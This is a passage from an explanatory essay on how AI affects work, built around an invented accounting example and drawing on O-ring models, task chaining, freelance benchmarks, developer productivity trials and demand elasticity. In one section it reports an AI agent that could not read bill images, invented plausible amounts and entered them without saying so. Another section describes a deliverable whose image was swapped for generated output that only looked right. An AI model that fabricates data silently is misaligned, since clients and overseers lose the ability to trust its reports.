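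0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

The average task score is 90 percent, but about 40 percent of audits contain an error. To get all five tasks right in 90 percent of audits, the system would have to do each task correctly about 98 percent of the time.

Errors may not be independent. A system that gets each of five tasks right 90 percent of the time gets all five right for 90 percent of clients if it always fails on the same difficult clients, but for only 50 percent if it never fails twice on the same client. If errors are independent and a person finds and fixes half of them before the next task begins, accuracy rises to 95 percent on each task and 77 percent on all five. But that person's time costs money, and GDPval's figures show that checking can use up most of what AI saves.

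The other calculation is about time, and it applies even if AI never makes a mistake. In the invented example used earlier, a chatbot that halved the time for 30 percent of the accountant's work saved 15 percent of the week. Output per hour then rises by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 18 percent. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/f)

where s is the share of working time that AI affects and f is how many times faster those tasks become. Even if AI did the 30 percent instantly, output per hour would rise by only 43 percent. If tasks that need added software also count, s is 0.65. Output per hour then rises by 48 percent if AI halves the time and almost triples if AI does the tasks instantly. Supervising audits, the remaining 35 percent, sets the limit.

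### When one weak task spoils the rest

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which tasks multiply instead of adding up. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest form, the value of output is

Y = B · q(1) · q(2) · … · q(n)

B is the value when workers do every task perfectly, and q(i) is the quality of task i, between 0 and 1. Five tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, give 0.59 of the full value, as in the accountant's case.

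In this model, the benefit of improving one task depends on all the others. Raising a task from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.066 of B when the other four are at 0.9, and 0.096 of B when they are at 0.99. In a sum of task scores, by contrast, a task contributes the same amount however well the others are done. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes a 2015 passage in which David Autor applies this dependence to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

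In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas considers this kind of dependence plausible for most real production. His examples include a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. Accounting fits less neatly. An audit with the wrong scope may be worthless, but an accountant can often correct an entry in the wrong account, and a mistake in one client's books doesn't harm another client.

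In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to AI and account for how workers divide their time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has 40 hours for five tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by eight. A machine does any task at quality 1, and output is the product of the five qualities.

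| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 |
| 5 | none | 1.00 |

The gains are unrealistically large because quality in this example rises with time and has no ceiling, but the pattern matches Gans and Goldfarb's three results. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next. The first machine adds 1.44 to output and the second adds 2.19. Firms may also have to automate several tasks at once. If each machine costs 1.6 units of output, buying one loses money but buying two is profitable. Finally, partial automation can raise labour income. A worker paid a fixed share of output earns most when the machine does three tasks.

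An exposure index that weights the five tasks equally would give this occupation a score of 1 because the machine can do all of them, but the firm does best by leaving two to the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up task scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way.

That conclusion holds only if extra time improves the remaining tasks and customers pay for the improvement. An accountant with more time to decide the scope of an audit may well do it better. But another hour of work doesn't make a correct journal entry more correct, and if most of the remaining tasks are like that, the firm may pay for fewer hours.

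### Handing over neighbouring tasks together

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, start from the order in which people do tasks. A firm can have a worker do a step by hand, or have AI do it while a worker writes the request and checks the result. It can also give AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a worker check only the result of the last step.

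If a worker needs c minutes to prompt and check one attempt, and the attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected time is c/q, because the worker repeats the process until it succeeds. For a chain of m steps, the expected time is

c(m) / (q(1) · q(2) · … · q(m))

Each added step lowers the chance of success, but the worker still makes only one check. In the example below, the numbers come from Demirer and colleagues and the accounting labels are invented.

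| Step | Minutes by hand | Minutes to prompt and check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected minutes with AI, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the transactions | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Sort out the unclear ones | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Summarize the result | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6 minutes, even though about three in four attempts fail. The firm gives AI the middle step, which AI does badly, because having a person do it would break the chain, and someone would then have to spend 25 minutes on the first step. A researcher rating each task separately would call the middle step unexposed.

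This result depends on how easily the worker can check the work. In the model, looking at the summary reveals an error in the sorting, and this takes no longer than checking the summary alone. That check takes four minutes, and if it took more than about nine, the chain would be slower than doing the steps separately. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer checks don't remove the advantage as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less time than doing that step separately. The model also treats each new attempt as independent, though an AI system that misreads an unclear transaction once may do so every time.

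The order of a job's steps matters as well as their content. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well, each taking 8 minutes by hand, and two that it does badly, each taking 6. If the two kinds of step alternate, no chain saves time, so the worker does everything by hand and the job takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does them as a chain and the job takes about 24 minutes. The exposure score is the same in both cases, even though AI does none of the steps in the first and half of them in the second.

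The model also predicts that gains from better AI arrive in jumps. A slightly better system saves a little time on the steps it already does. Once it is reliable enough to do a longer chain of steps, the firm rearranges the work and the savings grow faster. So a period of small gains doesn't show that later gains will be small.

### Do people use AI for neighbouring tasks?

O\*NET doesn't record the order in which workers do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues tested the model with a classification of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members list activities in the order practitioners do them. The classification covers only operational business processes, so the researchers also had a language model put each O\*NET occupation's tasks in order. They then added the 2023 exposure ratings and Anthropic's early records of Claude use.

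In both datasets, the tasks people do with AI are consecutive steps in a workflow far more often than they would be by chance. Of two similar steps, the one whose neighbours involve AI is also more likely to involve AI. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI for less of the work when those steps are more scattered.

These findings fit the model, but they have other possible explanations. Neighbouring tasks often use the same files and software, so an accountant who opens a chatbot for one task may keep it open for the next without handing it a chain of tasks. Matching chats to O\*NET tasks also produces errors, as the comparison of company logs with surveys showed. The task order is less of a concern, because the language model's ordering largely agreed with the practitioners' lists and with computer logs of actual work.

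### Weakly and strongly bundled jobs

A firm can also change which tasks make up a job. Luis Garicano and co-authors distinguish weakly bundled jobs, whose tasks a firm can separate cheaply, from strongly bundled ones, where separation is costly. If AI can do a task in a weakly bundled job, the firm can assign that task to AI and leave the worker a narrower job. In a strongly bundled job, the worker keeps the task and may use AI for it. Two occupations with the same exposure score could therefore change in different ways.

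Demirer and colleagues give the cost of separation a formula. The firm's wage bill for one job is

(sum of skill costs) × (working time + hand-off time)

A firm pays for all the skills a job requires during every hour, so it would prefer narrow jobs. But each split adds hand-off time, in which one worker explains to the next what they did and why. Suppose supervising an audit requires skills that cost $60 an hour, preparing journal entries requires other skills that cost $20 an hour, and each task takes ten hours. One person with both sets of skills costs $80 an hour for 20 hours, or $1,600. Two specialists cost $800 plus the hand-off. If the supervisor explains the work, splitting the job saves money only when the hand-off takes less than about 13 hours.

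Most accounting hand-offs are shorter than that, so the example suggests a weak bundle. But the formula tends to overstate the case for splitting because it assumes that the two tasks share no skills. Demirer and colleagues' example of a strong bundle is a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cheaper worker could do it, but finding and instructing one would hold up the class.

AI favours broad jobs by reducing the skills they require, but it also favours narrow ones by making hand-offs easier. Demirer and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger. To apply the distinction to real occupations, researchers would need to know how hard it is to separate each pair of tasks, and O\*NET's task ratings don't include that.

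### Tests of whole freelance projects

Benchmark builders can avoid adding up tasks by testing a complete piece of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with 240 freelance projects, including product designs, animated videos, architectural drawings and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers sorted the projects by Upwork's categories because they found O\*NET less suited to freelance work.

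Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of deliverables that pass. The evaluators agreed 94 percent of the time, partly because most of the AI work was clearly unacceptable.

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, and GPT-5 had 1.7 percent. GPT-5 won 39 percent of its comparisons on GDPval. Dependence between tasks isn't the only possible reason for the gap, because the Remote Labor Index also has longer projects and far more visual work than GDPval.

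These first scores are now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before testing was complete.

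Part of the sixfold rise comes from a better set-up. The budget per project rose from the $30 reported in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The agents also had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic reviewed each draft. But AI companies have released stronger models since then, so 15.8 percent probably understates what agents can do now.

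The failures in the 2025 tests show how one step can spoil a project. About 18 percent of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, which can make all the earlier work useless. Another 15 percent had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one 3D view to the next. Each view might pass as a separate task, but the client needs them to match. The most common problem, at 46 percent, was poor quality, which can occur without any dependence between steps.

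The newer results also contradict a simple version of the compounding argument. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, an agent that completes 16 percent of ten-hour projects would complete 0.16⁴, or fewer than one in a thousand, of the 40-hour projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, and may have risen slightly. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, so the curve is imprecise, but a drop that steep would probably show.

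The hours a task takes a person are therefore a poor measure of how many steps an agent could fail at. Agents can write code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music. Success seems to depend more on whether a project includes a step that agents can't do, which acts as a bottleneck, than on small risks that build up with the project's length.

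One GPT-5.5 project shows how checking only the last of several dependent tasks can miss errors in the earlier ones. A client wanted a bathroom redesigned, with a floor plan and realistic images. The image of the room should have been rendered from a 3D model, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen, and the image came from an image generator instead. The image looked good, so a client who checked only that would have accepted it.

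The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. If checks in a workplace were this unreliable, the case for long chains would be weaker, because Demirer and colleagues assume in their calculation that the final check catches every failure.

The Remote Labor Index still leaves out some kinds of dependence, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index alongside GDPval and another professional benchmark. They expect progress on all three to track real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole profession.

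### How agents' steps differ from people's

A project score doesn't show where the work went wrong. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agent set-ups doing the same 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a logo. Software grouped the mouse clicks, keystrokes and commands into steps, each with a stated goal, and the researchers matched people's steps with the agents'.

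At this level, people and agents worked in much the same way. They shared 83 percent of steps, and the shared steps came in the same order 99.8 percent of the time. But one level down, agents wrote programs for almost everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used visual software such as Excel and PowerPoint. The agents' finer steps matched 34.9 percent of the steps of people who also programmed, and 7.1 percent of the steps of people who didn't.

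In a chain of tasks, it matters that people who work in visual software see each result as they produce it. Workers who programmed tended to stop and check intermediate results, and many people reread the instructions during long tasks. Some agents checked their files too, but not reliably. One agent couldn't read images of bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. An accountant who received only the finished spreadsheet would have little reason to suspect that the first step had failed.

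The agents took 88 percent less time than people on tasks both completed, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. In one case, an agent got stuck finding the right files for a data analysis. When a person did that step, the agent completed the rest correctly, and the pair finished 68.7 percent faster than the person working alone. Without that step the agent produced nothing useful, although counting the steps it could do would have made it seem nearly able to do the task.

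Wang and colleagues also found that freelancers who used AI for individual steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7 percent slower because they spent time checking and debugging. The slowdown is weak evidence that handing over a whole task makes people slower. Only about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task, which leaves about three. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and the less skilled ones may have been more likely to hand everything over.

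All these agents date from 2025, and two of the four set-ups ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may read a scanned bill correctly, but the similarity in the order of steps is likely to last longer, because anyone analysing data has to collect it first.

### Longer sequences and reorganized work

Someone who expects rapid automation can reply that agents now complete much longer sequences, so errors compound less than these examples suggest. Recent results support this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent on banking, law and consulting tasks that take professionals several hours, according to *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from Mercor, which makes the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates AI agents, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder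 to measure.

Models do less well on tests of ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can meet two thirds of the requirements and still leave work that a colleague has to finish or redo.

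The other part of the reply is that firms don't have to keep today's tasks. O\*NET lists "Examine inventory to verify journal and ledger entries" because accountants now do that as a separate task. If a firm's stock system recorded every movement and AI matched the records to the ledger each night, most of that task could disappear, even if no AI system could do it the way an accountant does. A rating of the current task would miss this. Demirer and colleagues' model would miss it too, because it assumes a fixed set of steps and lets the firm change only who does them and how it groups them.

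There are early signs that people are redrawing the boundaries between tasks. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients of freelancers were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Freelance clients can change a project brief much more easily than an accounting firm can change its jobs, so employees' tasks may change more slowly. Both OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in the result.

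When firms reorganize work, today's task list becomes a less reliable upper limit on what AI could do, but each new sequence of tasks must still work from end to end. An accounting firm that combined all five tasks into one automated process would still have to decide who sets the scope of the audit and who would catch the system's mistakes.

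## Tacit knowledge, context and judgement

Deciding the scope of an audit is hard to hand over partly because experienced auditors can't fully explain how they do it. They may sense from a client's accounts that the stock figures need more attention, yet struggle to turn that into instructions for a trainee. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognizing a face among thousands without being able to say how.

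O\*NET's task statements describe what workers do but mostly leave out how they do it, so even a complete list of tasks would contain little tacit knowledge.

In 2014 David Autor used what he called Polanyi's paradox to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers had to write out every step of a task, so they couldn't automate tasks that nobody could describe. Computers took over payroll calculations, which follow stated rules. They took over little of managing people or cleaning hotel rooms, two jobs with very different pay that both depend on skills workers can't spell out.

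Autor saw two ways around the obstacle. Engineers could simplify the surroundings so that a machine needed less skill, as they do in factories, or they could let machines learn from examples. He expected the second approach to improve but found its results inconsistent at the time.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state the rules. If developers train it on enough ledgers completed by accountants, it can learn which account an odd invoice belongs in, even if the accountants would disagree about why. Language models also write good, tactful letters to late-paying customers, although nobody has a full set of rules for writing them.

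So workers being unable to describe a skill is no longer a good reason to think that AI can't acquire it. It matters more whether the skill leaves traces that a developer can collect. The table applies this to invented examples from accounting.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Can AI learn it from past work? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in recorded work | Which account an unusual invoice belongs in | Often, given enough ledgers |
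| Local facts | The client closed a warehouse last week | No, but someone can tell it |
| Relationships | The finance director plays down problems in writing and is franker by phone | Only as far as people wrote it down |
| Unrecorded practice | Senior staff walk through the stockroom before trusting a count | Only after someone records it |

Local facts aren't tacit in Polanyi's sense, since anyone at the client could state them in a sentence. A more capable model wouldn't know about the warehouse either, but an ordinary one with access to the client's email might. Many failures that people blame on missing tacit knowledge probably come from missing local facts, and firms can fix them by giving AI more access, if clients and privacy rules allow it.

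Records also tend to leave out the reasons for a decision. A ledger may show that an accountant set aside 4 percent for customers who won't pay, but not the phone call that led to the figure. A system trained on such ledgers would learn how much accountants usually set aside, which is a poor guide when a particular customer is about to go bankrupt.

Hua and colleagues draw on workplace studies to argue that much of the knowledge people use at work sits in documents, systems and colleagues. In Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation, for instance, what each crew member knew and could do depended on their place in the team and the instruments in front of them. This knowledge varies between workplaces, and even between stages of one workflow. A model can therefore learn a great deal about accounting in general and still lack the knowledge it needs to work for a particular client.

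### What a complete request does for the model

The task "Prepare detailed reports on audit findings" starts once the findings exist and somebody has decided to report them. A benchmark request usually also specifies who will read the report, its format and the files to use. Hua and colleagues compare reviewing a grant application from a prepared dossier with reviewing it from a whole archive. Working from the dossier is a different and easier job because whoever prepared it has already judged which evidence matters.

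GDPval's requests do the same, and its rules leave out work that depends on tacit knowledge, company software or conversation. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to find out what they should be working on. The public tasks come with about two reference files on average, and half have one or none, so there is little to search through. Experts still rated these tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation's work. They may have been judging the type of work and not how it reaches the worker.

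To measure the effect of context, OpenAI cut the requests to an average of 42 percent of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and detailed expectations about format. In expert grading, GPT-5 did worse on these than on the full requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

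The experiment supports the view that GDPval scores depend on somebody having done the preparation. It is weaker evidence that AI is especially bad at working without that preparation, because OpenAI describes no test of human experts working from the short requests, and they might have done worse too. Some of the drop may also come from format, since a model can lose a comparison without misunderstanding the work if the request doesn't mention that the client wants a one-page PDF. The experiment also removed only information that a writer had already put into words. A careful reader could still find the missing data locations in the files, but couldn't recover a conversation that nobody recorded. OpenAI ran the experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates don't match the main results, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

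In newer tests, the agent has to find more of the context itself. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, has 50 simulated tax cases with 1,789 files, or about 36 per case. In one, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. Owners who have lived in a home for at least two of the five years before the sale can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain. An agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify. It didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if a sale fell through and the next one took too long.

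The tax rule is public, and the agent applied it correctly to the question. But it lacked a tax adviser's habit of checking what else could go wrong for the client. Surge AI chose the example to illustrate its own product, and one case can't show how often agents make this mistake. The example does show that benchmarks can test some professional judgement, as long as an expert has first noticed the issue and written it into the grading.

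Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work also require models to gather context. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job, AI had failed every task, according to Hong and colleagues. The best models averaged 65 percent in October, which suggests fast progress, although the tasks and grading had changed. This average doesn't show whether missing context or missing skill holds the models back.

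### Developers working on their own code

Software provides better evidence on context, because researchers have run trials in which chance decides when a developer may use AI. The best known is now mainly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR. They worked on large open-source projects, with 1.1 million lines of code on average, to which they had contributed for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks from their project, 246 in total, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was

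S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The tasks took an estimated 19 percent longer with AI. The raw gap was 34 percent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers adjusted for that. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could contain similar errors.

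Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two concern context. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well, and they reported that it didn't use important tacit knowledge about the project. The others were the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output (developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions), and too much optimism about what AI could do. The researchers warn that 246 tasks are too few to test each explanation properly.

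The result for familiar tasks may also have a simpler cause. People who know the code well already work fast, so any tool has less time to save, however much it knows about the project. Some of the local knowledge was also written down. In early tests, agents working alone on several of the same projects often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules. A model could learn many of those standards by reading the contribution guidelines.

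Other early trials mostly fit the idea that AI helps less when the worker has context the AI lacks. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, developers wrote a very basic web server 56 percent faster with AI. That task needs no knowledge of any project, and AI models were probably trained on many similar programs. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes a trial with 4,867 developers at three large companies. The average gain was 26 percent, but senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent evidence that gains went mostly to experienced developers. Both findings could be right, because an experienced developer who has just joined a project doesn't yet know its codebase.

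METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's data had become unreliable. The table gives the estimated change in task time with AI for both trials.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial (February–June 2025) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
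| 10 of them who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) thinks the second trial probably understates the time AI saves. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on six and 80 percent on four. The saving across all ten is 38 percent, but if the developer holds back those four, the trial measures 10 percent. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

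The second trial gives some reason to doubt that missing context was the main obstacle. The estimate for returning developers, who had been slower with AI on projects they knew well, moved furthest towards a time saving. Many of the new recruits worked on smaller and newer projects, where an AI system has less local practice to learn, yet their estimated saving was smaller. This is only a hint, because the intervals are wide and selection was heavy. If it holds up, better models and agents that read through the project may have supplied much of the context that was missing in early 2025.

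METR has since tried a design that avoids the selection problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot from November, gave everyone the same job, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more with a research task. But nobody worked without AI, and giving everyone the same task removed the years of familiarity that made the 2025 trial interesting. Unlike OpenAI with its shortened requests, METR has not varied how much project knowledge the AI receives in any of its trials, so it is still unknown how much of the remaining gap comes from context.

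### Producing work and judging it

When AI drafts the journal entries, the accountant's remaining work is often to judge whether they are right. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, tries to measure how much of each occupation consists of producing work and how much of judging it. He used a language model to score all 19,265 task statements in an older O\*NET release, without showing it the occupation titles. Writing, calculating and operating score high on execution, while reviewing, auditing and diagnosing score low. He scored the tasks separately for whether AI could do them.

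The distinction between execution and evaluation is separate from the one between routine and non-routine work. Complex surgery is non-routine execution, and checking a document against a fixed standard is routine evaluation. Accountants are relatively routine evaluators by Gan's scores. An exposure index would treat financial examiners and programmers as similar because AI is capable of much of the work in both jobs, even though examiners mostly judge and programmers mostly produce.

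To check the model's scores, four people independently rated a random sample of 200 statements. The scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four ratings. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.89, because a typical pair of raters differed by 24 points on a 100-point scale. The model also predicted the average of any three raters better than the fourth rater did, so its scores are much like those people give on average.

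A task statement can be read correctly and still leave out part of the work. "Prepare adjusting journal entries" sounds like execution, but it doesn't mention that a careful accountant judges each entry while making it. The execution scores probably understate judgement in jobs where people check their own work as they go. They also add little to O\*NET's existing ratings of evaluation activities for predicting job growth. Gan presents the main benefit as having execution and AI capability scores for the same list of tasks.

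White-collar occupations with a higher execution share grew more slowly in every period he examined. The figures below are the yearly difference in job growth for an occupation whose execution share is 10 percentage points higher.

| Period | Difference in growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | −0.9% |
| 2016–2019 | −1.4% |
| 2019–2022 | −1.0% |
| 2022–2025 | −1.4% |

Gan found no break after 2022, which is consistent with the pattern having causes older than ChatGPT. But he could have detected only a change almost as large as the slopes, so he may have missed a moderate effect of AI. The pattern also comes mostly from differences between broad families of occupations, such as office support and management. Within a family, the link between execution and growth shrinks by about four fifths and is no longer statistically significant. The results are useful mainly as a warning against attributing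 any decline in clerical jobs after 2022 entirely to AI.

### More drafts for the same reviewers

If AI makes drafts cheap, the number of drafts can grow faster than the time people have to check them. Gan writes the share that gets a check as

checked share = min(1, m + (1 − m) · V / (κ · G))

The share of work that gets checked depends on how much of the checking software can do, how much time reviewers have, how long each draft takes to check, and how many drafts there are. Suppose software checks 20 percent of an accounting firm's entries, and reviewers have time for half of the rest. The firm then checks 60 percent. If AI doubles the number of entries and the firm hires no more reviewers, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 40 percent. Software that could check everything would remove the problem, so it matters whether anyone can write down the standard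 for a good entry.

Gan's occupation data contain no counts of drafts or reviewers, so he looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewed submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. The number of reviews per paper stayed near four, partly because the conference began requiring every submission to have an author registered to review. There is some sign that reviews became less thorough, as their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026 and reviewers' stated confidence fell slightly, mostly before 2024. Machine learning as a field was also growing fast, so the rise in submissions was not necessarily caused by AI-written papers.

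Software teams face a similar strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which follows one company's developers for 28 months as AI came to write most of their code, cites research in which the extra maintenance fell on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. It also cites an experiment where code written with AI was no harder for later developers to maintain, so code quality doesn't necessarily fall as volume grows.

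### Where future reviewers learn to judge

In the longer term, AI could reduce the number of people able to judge its work. Polanyi thought that when people can't put a skill into words, they pass it on by example, from master to apprentice. A junior accountant who prepares hundreds of entries, gets some wrong and hears why may learn to spot a bad entry at a glance. If AI prepares the entries and firms hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get that practice.

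Gan describes the number of senior evaluators with a simple equation:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) · S(t) + μ · N(t − L)

Suppose a country has 1,000 senior auditors, 3.3 percent leave each year, and 33 juniors who have finished ten years of training replace them. If firms halve their junior intake today, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for ten years. It then falls slowly towards 500, reaching about 750 some 31 years from now. By the time anyone noticed a shortage, a decade of smaller intakes would already be in training.

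The equation covers only headcount, and it would apply to any occupation that trains its own seniors. The more distinctive prediction is that each remaining senior would have worse judgement because they had practised less. Some payroll studies find that the number of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen since 2022, but even if AI caused the fall, it wouldn't show that anyone's judgement had got worse.

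Whether the worry is justified depends on how people learn to judge. A trainee who corrects a hundred AI-drafted entries a day may see more mistakes than one who writes ten, and could learn faster. Or the trainee may learn to approve whatever looks tidy without ever working out where the numbers come from. Demand for human judgement may also fall. Gan assumes that some demand will always remain because of certification, legal liability and the need for someone to take responsibility for the decision, but AI could still take over much of the checking behind it.

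His data end in 2025, and most juniors who started after ChatGPT's release are years away from senior posts. To test the idea, researchers would need to follow people who trained with and without AI, and compare how many errors they catch once they sign off accounts themselves.

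## From exposure to the replacement of labour

After an AI system has been shown to do a task, several other things must happen before it replaces a worker, and exposure scores measure none of them.

### Five conditions for substitution

1. AI has to cost less in total. The firm pays for adapting the system, running it, checking its work and repairing its mistakes, as well as for the licence.
2. Firms have to adopt it. Managers may doubt that it works or have other plans for it. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, cite an experiment in which employers saw evidence of what AI can do. They raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate but left their hiring plans alone, because they expected higher productivity and new roles.
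3. Law, clients and insurers have to allow it. A human auditor has to sign an audit report and answer for it in court. That rule protects the person who signs, but it does much less for the juniors who prepare the file.
4. The firm has to reorganise the work. If AI saves each accountant 15 percent of the week, a firm with 20 accountants has freed the equivalent of three jobs, but only in pieces of six hours. To cut a post, it has to move tasks between people. It may prefer to let everyone spend the time on the remaining tasks, as in the O-ring model.
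5. Customers must not buy so much more at the lower price that the firm needs the freed hours after all.

Some researchers now build part of this list into their ratings. In the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a task counts as exposed only if current technology can do a real share of it at an acceptable quality and cost. A separate label records whether the technology would only substitute for labour. This is more informative than a plain exposure score, but a rating can't show how many firms will act or how customers will respond.

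### When cheaper work creates jobs

Suppose 100 accountants prepare 1,000 sets of accounts a year, and AI cuts the hours for each set by 20 percent. If clients still want 1,000 sets, 80 accountants are enough. But competing firms will probably pass on some of the saving, and cheaper accounts attract more clients. How many more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant,

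sales after / sales before = (price after / price before)^(−e)

and the number of accountants is the hours per set multiplied by the sets sold. The table gives the result for two cases. In one, wages are the firm's only cost, so the price falls by 20 percent. In the other, wages are half the cost and the rest stays the same, so the price falls by only 10 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Accountants needed if wages are the whole cost | Accountants needed if wages are half the cost |
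|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 84 |
| 1 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 | 125 | 99 |
| 3 | 156 | 110 |

Employment rises when demand is elastic enough. Economists often give the threshold as 1, but that holds only when wages are the whole cost and the firm passes on the entire saving. When wages are half the cost, the elasticity has to exceed about 2.1. The cost of the AI system would raise the threshold further.

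The elasticity of demand probably differs even within accounting. A company legally required to have one audit a year won't buy a second if the price falls, but small businesses that now keep their own books might well pay for bookkeeping if it became cheap. The same system could therefore reduce jobs in auditing and add them in bookkeeping. If AI takes over all the work in a job, however, more sales won't create more jobs.

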